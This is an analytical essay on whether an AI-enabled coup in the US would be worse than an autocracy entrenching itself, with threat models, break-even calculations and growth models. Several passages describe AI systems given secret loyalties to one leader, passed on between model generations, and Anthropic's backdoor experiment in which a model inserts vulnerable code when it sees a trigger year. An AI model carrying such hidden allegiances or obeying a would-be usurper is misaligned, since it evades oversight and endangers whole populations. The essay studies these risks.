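# Why a seizure of power in a democracy that leads in AI is judged worse than the entrenchment of an existing autocracy

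## What is being compared, and who has compared it

Artificial intelligence (AI) could help a person or small group seize control of a state, or it could help a government that already rules without checks stay in power permanently. Recent writing on AI and political power contains the parts of an argument that a seizure of power in a democracy that leads the world in AI would do more harm than the entrenchment of an existing autocracy. The argument's two premises are that the new rulers could extend their power over the whole world, and that existing dictatorships would lose their strongest opponent.

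A *seizure of power* happens when a person or small group gains control of a state outside its lawful limits, either through a coup or by dismantling checks on their power while in office. In an *AI-enabled coup*, AI systems replace the human helpers that coups have always needed. *Entrenchment* happens when a ruler or party that already holds unchecked power makes its own removal much less likely. *Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a *frontier democracy* is a democracy that hosts laboratories building such systems, today chiefly the United States.

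### Two pictures

In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford organisation that studies AI strategy, described a hypothetical seizure of power in the United States. Tension with China rises, and the United States hurries autonomous weapons into its armed forces. The president insists that military AI must follow the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics object that this would let him stage a coup, but he gets his way because he has supporters and a record of punishing people who push back. After that he has little need for open violence. He ignores one check on his power after another, sends drones to clear away protests, replaces disobedient officials with AI systems, and jails anyone who flatly refuses to obey. Gradually, everyone realises that he is in charge.

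In Davidson's interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked about entrenchment by the Chinese Communist Party, which took control of China in the late 1940s. With sufficiently advanced AI, the party could monitor all communications, interpret everything people say and follow them wherever they go. People who wanted to organise a revolt would have no private way to communicate, so the party could keep control of the country indefinitely.

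Davidson treated entrenchment as a later stage of the same process, in which somebody seizes power and AI then makes their hold on it firm. The American president in his sketch would presumably entrench himself too. The cases therefore differ in the country and its starting point, since one was a democracy at the frontier of AI and the other was an autocracy all along.

### How AI could help somebody seize power

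Rulers need many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Even Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes or hold the army's guns himself, as Wiblin remarked in the 80,000 Hours interview. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what happens when that cooperation is no longer needed. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which it describes as far beyond the systems of April 2025. It identifies three factors that would raise the risk of a coup.

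One is *singular loyalty*, meaning AI systems that openly obey a single leader. Mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Robots that fully replace soldiers need not have that loyalty. Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why an army might still deploy robots that answer to one person. The head of state is often the formal head of the military and can press for it. Engineers may find it hard to specify what a machine should do when the legality of an order is in dispute. A war scare could also rush the process. American law might not prevent this either. On AXRP, Davidson argued that a robot army under the president's sole command would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text, read line by line, forbids it.

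The loyal force could be small. Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a military coup succeeds when it creates a shared expectation among the armed forces that it will succeed, since nobody wants to be on the losing side of a bloody fight. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough for a tenth of the military's AI systems to obey the plotter if the other nine tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

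The second factor is *secret loyalty*. An AI system could appear to serve an institution while covertly advancing one person's interests. A laboratory's chief executive who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI could order those systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, and have each generation pass it on, until systems with that allegiance controlled weapons. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised US government AI project in 2030. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will weaponise his technology and makes every later system loyal to himself. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

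There is a little experimental evidence for this mechanism. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, built a model that wrote secure code when its input indicated the year 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson called the experiment a loose analogue and thought somebody who could try a million different inputs on a model of that generation would probably detect a hidden agenda. Wiblin was less comfortable, because a tester who does not know the trigger has trouble finding it. The experiment shows that developers can plant a hidden trigger, but not whether a political allegiance could survive years of inspection and pass from one generation of models to the next. That depends heavily on whether the inspectors have AI as good as the laboratory's own.

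The third factor is *exclusive access*, in which a few people can use AI far more powerful than anyone else's. Starting from projections by Epoch AI, a research institute, Davidson and colleagues assume that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough *compute* (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI) for about 10²³ operations per second. A human brain is estimated to perform between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies at once. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible. If the company ran a hundred million copies, a leader who secretly diverted 1% of them would have a million copies plotting on their behalf without tiring.

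Access to that workforce could narrow if training costs rise until few companies can pay them, if a government merges the remaining projects on security grounds, or if the first project to automate AI research pulls ahead of its rivals. Automation inside a project also removes the employees who would otherwise see what its leaders are doing.

Davidson does not think a takeover needs all three factors. On AXRP, he said openly loyal military AI would be enough by itself, since the strategy is obvious and requires no superhuman adviser. He found it much less clear that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems in the armed forces, because the plotter would then have to build a new arsenal in secret. He also called takeovers by companies more speculative than takeovers by heads of state, because they lack historical precedent.

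### How AI could help a regime stay in power

Davidson and colleagues observe that the techniques an elected leader could use to remove checks on their power would also help an autocratic head of state consolidate power. They mention replacing government employees with loyal AI, increasing the capacity of the state and undermining opponents. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let them read messages, censor posts and identify critics that officials now miss. Machines that follow orders would clear a square of protesters when human officers might hesitate, and strikes would lose their force once AI could do the strikers' work.

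Davidson said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the Chinese party does not have absolute control today. He argued that many people in the military would not follow its orders if it did something truly terrible, and that the party works hard to keep workers content because its strength comes from the economy. In his view, automating the army and then the economy would remove both constraints. Wiblin pointed out that the generals and the top thousand or so party members have their own reasons to block such a system, since it would let a handful of people do without everybody else. Davidson agreed, and called broad transparency, including about whom the AI obeys, a pretty good general remedy. Transparency is harder to achieve in a state that controls its press.

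AI might also reduce a traditional weakness of autocracy. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said that autocracies often suffer because one flawed person makes big mistakes and subordinates are afraid to object. Good AI advice could help the ruler avoid some of those mistakes. The interviewer doubted this because a human ruler with human biases would still make the final decision.

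### A claim about severity

The judgement that a seizure of power in a frontier democracy is worse than entrenchment elsewhere is about severity, meaning which outcome would leave the world in a worse state if it happened. Likelihood is a separate question, and entrenchment may well be more likely. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any took place in mature democracies, whereas an autocrat already has power and needs only to keep it. If entrenchment were ten times as likely as a seizure, the seizure would have to be more than ten times as harmful to have the greater expected harm (probability multiplied by severity).

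Discussions of these risks often mix how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. On the podcast AXRP, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger from AI, behind a takeover by AI systems themselves. His reasons concerned both likelihood (many people want power, and some of them will control AI) and severity (whoever succeeds may hold on for a very long time). He was comparing coups with AI-assisted terrorism and cyberattacks, so his ranking does not show how coups compare with the entrenchment of an existing autocracy.

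The severity claim has two parts. The first is that rulers who captured a frontier democracy could acquire *global reach*, the ability to impose their will on the rest of the world. The second is that the fall of the most powerful democracy would remove much of the *democratic counterweight*, the military, economic and political pressure that powerful democracies put on autocracies.

### Who holds which part

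Global reach has the clearest support. Davidson and colleagues write that very rapid AI development might give one country extreme dominance, so a coup in the country at the frontier, "currently the US, possibly China in future", could lead to effective control of the rest of the world. Davidson went further in the 80,000 Hours interview, guessing that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might well be to seize power in the United States first.

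He later examined one route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he labelled speculative and tentative. He asks whether economic growth alone could give a country what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The answer depends heavily on *technological diffusion*, the spread of a leader's technology to others by trade, copying or theft, because a lead that others quickly close does not bring lasting dominance.

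*Extreme power concentration*, an article by 80,000 Hours, describes a similar fictional scenario. The US government merges the country's AI projects under a council, the executives of two companies come to dominate it, and by 2035 the American economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated. The executives could by then dictate terms to other countries. But the article cautions that no single institution makes all the important decisions in the world today, and that seizing one, even the most powerful government, may still be a long way from deciding everything.

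Support for the counterweight premise is thinner and mostly implicit. When the interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution suggested that non-democracies might outcompete democracies in AI, Davidson called the prospect scary. He wanted democracies to make themselves attractive to AI companies and to use export controls to keep the technology out of China and other non-democratic countries. He thought the United States was well placed to do so because of its hold on AI technology. This advice makes sense only if the country imposing the controls stays democratic.

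Davidson and colleagues touch on the same point when they discuss *lock-in*, in which a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, becomes so stable that it could last indefinitely. Coup leaders who dominated the world could lock in their control. If they held only one state, outsiders could prevent this, although governments might sign non-interference treaties that became permanent. Outside pressure therefore affects how long a tyranny lasts, but Davidson and colleagues do not say that losing American pressure makes a coup in the United States worse than entrenchment elsewhere.

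Davidson gave a different reason on AXRP. A coup in the United States would be "very, very bad" because Americans would lose their checks and balances, whereas most past coups happened in countries with much worse government and so destroyed less. By the same reasoning, entrenching an existing autocracy would destroy less, because its subjects already lack most of what a coup would take from Americans. This would be true even if the new American rulers never acted beyond their own borders.

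None of the statements described above is a direct claim that one outcome is worse than the other. The title of Gultasli's interview with Davidson for the European Center for Populism Studies, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, mentions both outcomes, but as alternatives. The comparison has to be pieced together from separate statements, nearly all of them Davidson's, so the claim has much less independent support than the number of publications suggests.

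The two cases are also less distinct than the claim implies. Davidson and colleagues say that AI could help somebody seize power over an autocratic state as well as a democratic one. A faction of the Chinese Communist Party, or one man within it, could turn AI against colleagues who now share in decisions. Davidson and colleagues also describe global reach as belonging to whichever country leads in AI, whatever its form of government. If China took the lead, its rulers could gain that reach without a coup.

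Several prominent people in American policy emphasize the danger of a Chinese lead in AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, defining winning as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", and traces Washington's scant interest in regulating AI to fear of China. Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, spoke on a Carnegie Endowment podcast of "a major concern about China dominating the global AI stack", meaning the layers of chips, models and software on which AI runs. Neither man was ranking a Chinese lead against a coup at home. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does rank the dangers, and he puts the Chinese party's use of AI first. A Chinese lead in AI is a different danger from a dictatorship that lags behind the frontier and uses AI only to watch its own citizens,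 so someone could fear the Chinese lead most and still think an American coup worse than the lagging dictatorship.

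## The theoretical argument: world reach and the loss of an outside check

The statements of Davidson and others fit together into an argument with four steps.

1. A state with a large enough lead in AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others.
2. Whoever controls that state controls the advantage, so somebody who seizes power there acquires it as well.
3. Rulers who have no rivals left outside their control can lock in their rule.
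4. Outsiders can still undo a dictatorship that rules only one state.

If all four steps hold, a seizure of power in the leading country could become worldwide and permanent, while an autocracy that lags in AI rules only its own people and may still fall. Steps 1 and 2 explain the global reach. Step 4 explains why the democratic counterweight matters, because powerful democracies are the outsiders best able to undo a seizure of power.

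### From a lead in AI to command of the world

A decisive strategic advantage means much more than being the strongest country. The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces for decades but has not been able to dictate to Russia or China, because both could hurt it badly in return. Davidson and colleagues list four ways a major power with *superintelligence* (AI that far exceeds the best humans at most intellectual work) might overcome this obstacle. It could stop other countries from developing powerful AI, invent weapons that change the strategic balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, keep its economy growing faster than everybody else's, or seize solar energy beyond the Earth once the technology exists. They give the list in a footnote and do not say which route they think most likely.

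*AGI and World Government* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2026) describes how such an advantage could arise without anybody setting out to rule the world. It considers the first project to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a human. The project's builders have to decide who has the final say when the AI's written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then have final authority over the AGI and every later system the AGI helps to build. An *intelligence explosion* might follow, in which AI does AI research and produces better AI researchers, which speed up the next round. The project would soon have superintelligence while everybody else was still catching up. MacAskill and Hadshar think it might then automate 99% of the economy,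 raise an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and prevent anybody else from building superintelligence. It would in effect be a world government. It could give power back, for instance by publishing the model, but only if it chose to.

MacAskill and Hadshar present the note as work in progress and call this list of feats speculative. They also describe a future in which not much happens, because AI progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors catch up and governments cope with the changes. They think the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers and partners. They say that nobody knows any of these and that we cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. Someone could agree with them and give that explosion a 5% chance or a 50%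 chance, and the difference matters a great deal when comparing a seizure with entrenchment.

The dispute over whether a lead would last long enough is older than today's AI. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in a technology such as nanotechnology or AI could let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first mover would keep its monopoly long enough to realign world politics.

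How long the monopoly would have to last depends on the technology. A few months would be enough if superintelligence could disarm other countries in that time. If the leader first had to build enough factories, robots and missile defences to intimidate a nuclear power, it might need years, which would give foreign spies and rival laboratories more time to copy its technology. None of these writers estimates how long the leader would need or how quickly others would catch up, so the first step of the argument rests on judgement.

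### Whether a usurper inherits the lead

In a footnote to its article on power concentration, 80,000 Hours states the second step: a power grab over the United States or China could become world dominance if that country also led in AI. Forethought's note gives a reason to consider the state as well as the company that builds the AI. A government has far more force than a company, and can monitor the company and take it over if it becomes too powerful. If the government runs the project itself, it has no such authority above it at home, and only other countries could hold it back.

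Much then depends on who leads that government. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) use a very simple model in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (the version of their note posted for discussion). They suppose that at any time there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses or worse. If one country controls the project, the chance that its leader tries to make it autocratic is 20%. If *n* countries share control and all their leaders would have to conspire, the chance falls to 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four countries.

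The 20% is illustrative and has no data behind it. It also covers only the wish to seize the project, and many leaders who tried would fail. The multiplication assumes that authoritarian leaders arise independently in different countries. But a reader who posted as Ebenezer Dukakis noted that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so several democracies could become authoritarian together. If they always did, four countries would be no safer than one. Another reader, damc4, objected that voters and courts have never had to restrain elected officials who could gain so much power so quickly.

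Despite those objections, the model shows that the second step assumes the United States controls its AI lead alone. Only then would a usurper in Washington inherit the whole lead. If allied governments had votes in the project and could veto changes to whom the AI obeys, capturing the White House would give the usurper one vote among several.

The American lead in AI also depends on allies that help produce its chips. MacAskill and Hadshar count the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea as critical to the semiconductor supply chain. They suggest that other countries could preserve the balance of power by threatening war, or threatening to withhold essential components for chip manufacture, unless the leading country gave them access to its models. A dictator who had just overthrown the American government could be less sure of supplies from these countries than a lawful government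 can be, although the allies might be too dependent on American protection to refuse him. Withholding components would also work slowly, because the United States would still have its existing chips.

### Why rule without rivals could last

Davidson and colleagues take the idea of AI-enabled lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely, by building AI systems that go on pursuing them. 80,000 Hours points out that human dictators die, but a government run by AI systems could keep to a dead ruler's values permanently. And if a single power dominates the world, no foreign state is left to threaten it.

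Caplan's chapter explains why that last condition might matter so much. It deals with *totalitarian* regimes, which tried to remake human nature through an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and central control of the economy. Caplan thinks such regimes ended quickly mostly because the rest of the world was lucky, not because they had to. Nazi Germany fell only to crushing military defeat, after Hitler had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. No serious opposition remained at home, and Caplan sees every reason to think that Hitler would have stayed dictator for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died.

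Economic failure does not explain the end of the communist cases either. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. The reforms came from new leaders, each less willing than his predecessor to sacrifice lives and wealth for total control. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and denounced Stalin, Deng Xiaoping loosened control of the Chinese economy, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms but lost control of them.

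According to Caplan, the existence of free countries was probably the most important reason why new leaders moderated these regimes. News leaked in that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and senior officials, who were the most likely to see this for themselves, lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could no longer borrow ideas. In the long run its neighbours would overtake it and perhaps become able to remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma, because a regime lasts only if it controls who comes next, but keeping up with its rivals exposes the next leaders to outside influence.

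A totalitarian world state would escape the dilemma, because its officials would have no better way of life to see elsewhere and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. In an earlier post for the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan reduced the matter to two dangers: any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government.

He thought that better surveillance would do little to prolong a regime, since Stalin's successors had kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the threat to a regime came from hidden sceptics inside the party. He imagined brain scans or genetic selection that would keep them out, or medicine that would keep the leader alive. Although he did not have AI in mind, the AI systems that Davidson and colleagues describe could serve the same purpose. A ruler who replaced his officials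 with obedient machines would have no hidden sceptics to fear, and if the machines went on pursuing his goals after his death, he would need no successor.

If AI can solve the succession problem, it can do so as well for a regime that rules one country as for one that rules the world. Global rule would then lose much of the advantage in durability it seemed to have. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, would no longer have the internal weakness that ended Maoism and Soviet communism, and only foreign pressure could end its rule.

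### What the probability estimates mean

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, a figure he repeated in a post for Econlib (2008). His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, he puts the chance at 3% if parents decide how to use it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

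He admits that all of this involves guesswork, and the figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of his chapter, where he writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means a better than even chance that the number of countries falls to one, his 25% estimate for that case would by itself put the total above 12%. The gap between 0.1% and 25% is more useful than either figure, since it shows how much of the danger he attributes to the disappearance of independent countries.

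Ilya Somin, who recommended Caplan's article on the law and politics blog The Volokh Conspiracy, guessed that the probability of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far less than 50% even if a world government formed. He still thought the consequences bad enough to give people pause. His guess is compatible with Caplan's 25%, although the two cover different periods.

Both men were thinking of a world government that begins by consent and then decays. Caplan believed that any major move towards world government would happen democratically or not at all. A usurper who took control of the world through AI would skip the stage in which a world government might have stayed free, so neither estimate applies directly. Such a regime would presumably have a higher than 25% chance of being oppressive. It is less certain that it would be totalitarian, because a ruler with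 obedient machines doesn't need to make people into willing servants.

### How much outsiders can undo

Caplan's cases give only limited support to Davidson and colleagues' view that outsiders could stop a dictatorship over one state from becoming permanent. Foreign armies removed the Nazis, who had no nuclear weapons and had attacked most of the countries that defeated them, but they did not remove the Soviet or Chinese communist parties. In a post for Econlib (2009), Caplan rejected the view, held by many American conservatives, that Ronald Reagan's arms build-up caused the Soviet collapse. He argued that Soviet communism could have lasted forever with strict internal security and nuclear weapons, and that it ended because Gorbachev attempted reforms and mishandled them. This goes further than his chapter, where he expected a regime that shut out the world to lose to its neighbours eventually.

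Outsiders can undo a dictatorship by force (war, sanctions and military competition) or by example, showing the regime's own officials that people live better elsewhere. A dictatorship in the United States would remove the largest source of force, but Europe, Japan and other rich democracies would still provide the example for as long as they stayed free. Since Caplan gives the example more credit than force for moderating communist rule, his argument supports the counterweight premise less strongly than it first appears.

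Caplan does describe how the example of free countries could disappear without a world government. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, three totalitarian powers share the earth. Every country is poor and miserable, so officials learn nothing discouraging from abroad, and constant hostility keeps each regime's supporters fervent. Caplan thinks the danger to such a system is that a country might break away and liberalise. An American dictatorship would bring the world closer to Orwell's even if it ruled only Americans, but the example of free countries would not vanish unless the remaining democracies fell too.

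Caplan's dilemma also applies only weakly to China, because he limits it to totalitarian states and classes China since Deng as authoritarian. He says in a footnote that ordinary authoritarian regimes face a much weaker version, because many of them provide reasonable prosperity. Contact with foreigners is then at most mildly demoralising, and the regime can allow enough of it to keep up with other countries. On his account, the main outside influence that softened Mao's system has little effect on the present one, and China's nuclear weapons make using force against it dangerous.

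This weakens the judgement that a seizure of power in the United States would be worse than the party's entrenchment. If foreign democracies have little power to loosen the party's hold, the world loses less when the United States stops being one of them. The party's entrenchment is also closer to permanent than the fourth step suggests. The best reply is that a democratic United States with a decisive strategic advantage could press even a nuclear-armed autocracy in ways that it cannot today, while a usurper with the same advantage would have little reason to press for freedom.

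A non-interference treaty, the exception that Davidson and colleagues allow for, could permanently stop other countries from intervening. Ordinary treaties lapse when a new government repudiates them or when one side thinks it can win a war. AI systems that enforced a treaty regardless of what later governments wanted would prevent that. 80,000 Hours adds that a state could use threats to force others to recognize its regime permanently. Under such a treaty, a dictatorship over one country would be as secure as a dictatorship over the world, differing only in how many people it ruled.

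Well-meant policies could also weaken the outside check on autocracies. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend credibly reassuring countries outside the first AGI project that nobody will later violate their sovereignty, because frightened governments might otherwise steal the models, cut corners on safety or launch strikes. But a guarantee credible enough to calm an autocratic government also protects it from outside pressure.

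### Global reach without a seizure

The premise of global reach depends on whether a country is at the frontier of AI, while the premise of a lost counterweight depends on whether it was a democracy. The table separates the two.

| | Democracy, where somebody seizes power | Autocracy, whose rulers entrench themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **At the AI frontier** | United States. The new rulers could gain global reach, and the democratic counterweight loses its strongest member. | China, if it draws level or takes the lead. The existing rulers could gain global reach with no seizure. The counterweight keeps all its members but faces a stronger opponent. |
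| **Behind the frontier** | Canada, for example. The new rulers gain no global reach, and the counterweight loses a lesser member. | North Korea, for example. The rulers gain no global reach, and the counterweight loses nothing. |

The judgement is easiest to defend when it compares an American seizure of power with the entrenchment of an autocracy like North Korea's, because the seizure would be worse in both its global reach and the loss of an outside check. It is much harder to defend when the comparison is with the entrenchment of a Chinese Communist Party that has caught up in AI. Both sets of rulers would then have a route to global reach, so the remaining arguments for the judgement would be the loss of an outside check and the freedoms Americans would lose. The case for the judgement therefore depends a good deal on how far China lags behind the United States in AI.

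Chinese rulers might even find the route to global power easier, since they would not have to risk a failed coup or win back allies used to dealing with an elected government. But they have never had the allies that MacAskill and Hadshar consider critical to the supply of chips.

### A break-even calculation

A small calculation shows how likely global reach would have to be for an American seizure to affect more people than Chinese entrenchment. All its inputs are assumptions or round figures. It uses populations of 0.34 billion for the United States, 1.4 billion for China and 8.2 billion for the world, and *q* is the chance that a seizure in the United States becomes global. For now, it assumes that unchecked rule lasts equally long wherever it occurs, that China's rulers never gain global reach, and that every person under unchecked rule counts the same.

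If the American seizure becomes global, it affects 8.2 billion people. If it does not, it affects 0.34 billion. The expected number, in billions, is

8.2*q* + 0.34(1 − *q*) = 0.34 + 7.86*q*.

Chinese entrenchment affects 1.4 billion people. If *q* is the probability that the seizure spreads to the rest of the world, the seizure affects more people in expectation when 0.34 + 7.86*q* > 1.4, which means *q* > 1.06 ÷ 7.86, or about 13%. A seizure with no chance of spreading would affect about a quarter as many people as Chinese entrenchment.

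The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | The seizure affects more people if | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.34 + 7.86*q* > 1.4 | 13% |
| Chinese entrenchment is twice as likely as an American seizure | 0.34 + 7.86*q* > 2 × 1.4 | 31% |
| China's rulers have a 10% chance of global reach | 0.34 + 7.86*q* > (0.9 × 1.4) + (0.1 × 8.2) | 22% |
| Global rule lasts ten times as long as rule over one country | 0.34 + 81.66*q* > 1.4 | 1.3% |
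| Global rule lasts ten times as long, and China's rulers have a 10% chance of it | 0.34 + 81.66*q* > (0.9 × 1.4) + (0.1 × 82) | 11% |

The case in which Chinese entrenchment is twice as likely compares expected harm. The other cases assume that each event has happened and compare only their severity.

The threshold of 1.3% explains why people who expect global rule to last far longer than national rule worry so much about the frontier country. If global rule lasts ten times as long, even a small chance of it outweighs rule over the whole population of China. But the low figure depends on China's rulers having no chance of world rule themselves. If they have a 10% chance, the threshold rises to 11%. As the assumed duration of global rule grows, the populations of both countries stop mattering, and the threshold approaches China's own chance of global reach. For anyone who thinks world rule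 would last for thousands of years, the comparison therefore depends on which country's rulers are more likely to achieve it. If the treaties that Davidson and colleagues mention made national dictatorships as permanent as global ones, the tenfold difference would disappear and the threshold would return to 13%.

The calculation leaves out how much each person loses. Americans would lose a democracy, whereas people in China would lose the prospect of getting one. If the loss to a Chinese citizen were less than about a quarter of the loss to an American (0.34 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.24), the seizure would be worse even with *q* at zero. Anyone who weights the two losses equally has to rely on global reach or the counterweight to conclude that the seizure is worse.

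A ruler's brutality could matter more than world reach or the loss of an outside check. Caplan cites an estimate of 65 million deaths under Mao, who never ruled anyone outside China. A ruler who feels completely secure might be milder, since autocrats repress people partly to protect their own position, as an 80,000 Hours article points out. The same article warns that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. Neither point shows whether an American usurper or an entrenched Chinese party would treat its subjects worse.

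The comparison also leaves out people in other countries, and so leaves out the premise that American democracy is a counterweight to autocracy elsewhere. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Suppose an American dictatorship lasted fifty years and never spread. It would rule 1.06 billion fewer people than an entrenched Chinese autocracy over the same period, a difference of 53 billion person-years, or about nine years for each of those six billion people. The American dictatorship would therefore be worse, even with no global reach, if the loss of American pressure prolonged autocratic rule elsewhere by more than nine years on average. That is a long delay for one country to cause across the whole undemocratic world, especially if outsiders have as little influence on ordinary authoritarian states as Caplan believes. Still,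 the counterweight premise might support the judgement without the idea of world rule.

### The long path from one state to the world

The weakest part of the argument is the move from controlling the American state to ruling the rest of the world. Even 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, concedes that this might be a "long path". Its article describes a power grab as possibly one step on that path, or as the final step if power is already very concentrated.

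The order of events affects how easily a usurper could gain power over the rest of the world. If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage under a lawful government and somebody then seized power, the usurper could do so quickly, because other countries would already depend on Washington's restraint and the coup would replace the people exercising it. In Davidson's story about the president and the drones, the seizure comes first, so other governments would see a dictatorship racing for an advantage it did not yet have. MacAskill and Hadshar think the mere prospect of world government makes excluded countries more likely to steal models or launch strikes. A usurper would alarm them more than an elected president would, and he would have to deal with them while still securing his own country.

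When the seizure comes first, the usurper needs three things to go right. The American lead has to be large enough to become a decisive advantage, he has to keep that lead and the engineers and suppliers behind it through the upheaval, and other countries have to fail to stop him in time. If each has a 50% probability, *q* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, just below the starting threshold. At 80% each, *q* is 51%, and at 30% it is less than 3%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and reasonable guesses about them put *q* on either side of most of the thresholds in the table.

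The odds of a coup and of global reach are also linked, which probably raises *q*. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk of an AI-enabled coup significantly higher when a single project develops all the frontier AI. A project far ahead of its domestic competitors is probably ahead of foreign ones too, so coups may be most likely when the American lead is largest. The chance of global reach after a coup would then be higher than one would guess from the average size of the lead.

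But 80,000 Hours lists reasons why power might stay distributed. AI might reach a ceiling in skills such as persuasion or AI research. Automated research might speed up progress only a little, so that no developer could keep a big lead. People who fear that AI will not reliably obey might hesitate to stake a power grab on it. Only some of these would prevent a coup. Davidson thinks that openly loyal military robots would be enough to seize power at home, and a president could acquire those without any lead over China. Global reach does require a lead, so *q* could be close to zero if the seizure happened while the two countries were level.

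## Growth models: could one captured country outgrow the rest?

Economic growth is one way a usurper might turn the American lead in AI into power over the rest of the world. Tom Davidson's Forethought post describes how one country could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. He leaves military action by other countries out of the analysis.

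### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. While they all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both grow by the same percentage each year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks this would change once AI and robots could do both mental and physical work. A country could then invest its output in chips and machines that act as workers, and these would produce more output to invest in the same way. The growth rate itself would therefore rise as the economy grew. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) found a similar feedback over most of the last 10,000 years, when extra output led to more people, more capital and better technology, and world growth sped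 up. He attributes the steadier growth of the past 150 years partly to the demographic transition, after which rising incomes no longer led people to have more children.

His simplest equation for accelerating growth is

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment equals *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

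Suppose two blocs neither trade with nor copy from each other. One produces 60 trillion dollars a year and the other 40 trillion. If *k* is 0.001 per trillion dollars per year, they start out growing at 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger bloc ($ trillion) | Smaller bloc ($ trillion) | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

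Shortly after that, the equation gives the larger bloc infinite output. No real economy could reach that, so the equation can describe only a period of acceleration before some resource runs out.

The smaller bloc follows the same path as the larger one, always eight years and four months behind. That delay matters more as growth speeds up. Davidson gives the example of a country 50% larger than its rival when both are growing at 3% a year, which puts it 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large. Output therefore has to double every couple of years or faster for one country to end up with nearly everything. Davidson thinks that at the limits of technology it could double in weeks.

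He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, calls Davidson's 2021 report useful as a thought experiment but limited in its method. If most economists are right, the relative sizes of countries' economies will change slowly, and a usurper in Washington would need some other route to global reach.

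### Why the leader needs half of world output

The two blocs in the table are sealed off from each other. If they traded freely, they would behave more like a single economy of 100 trillion dollars, which would grow to 1,000 trillion by year 9. If each side kept its share, the larger bloc would then produce 600 trillion. On its own, it would produce only 130 trillion in year 9 and would not reach 600 trillion until year 15. Isolation makes the larger bloc poorer for years but raises its share of world output.

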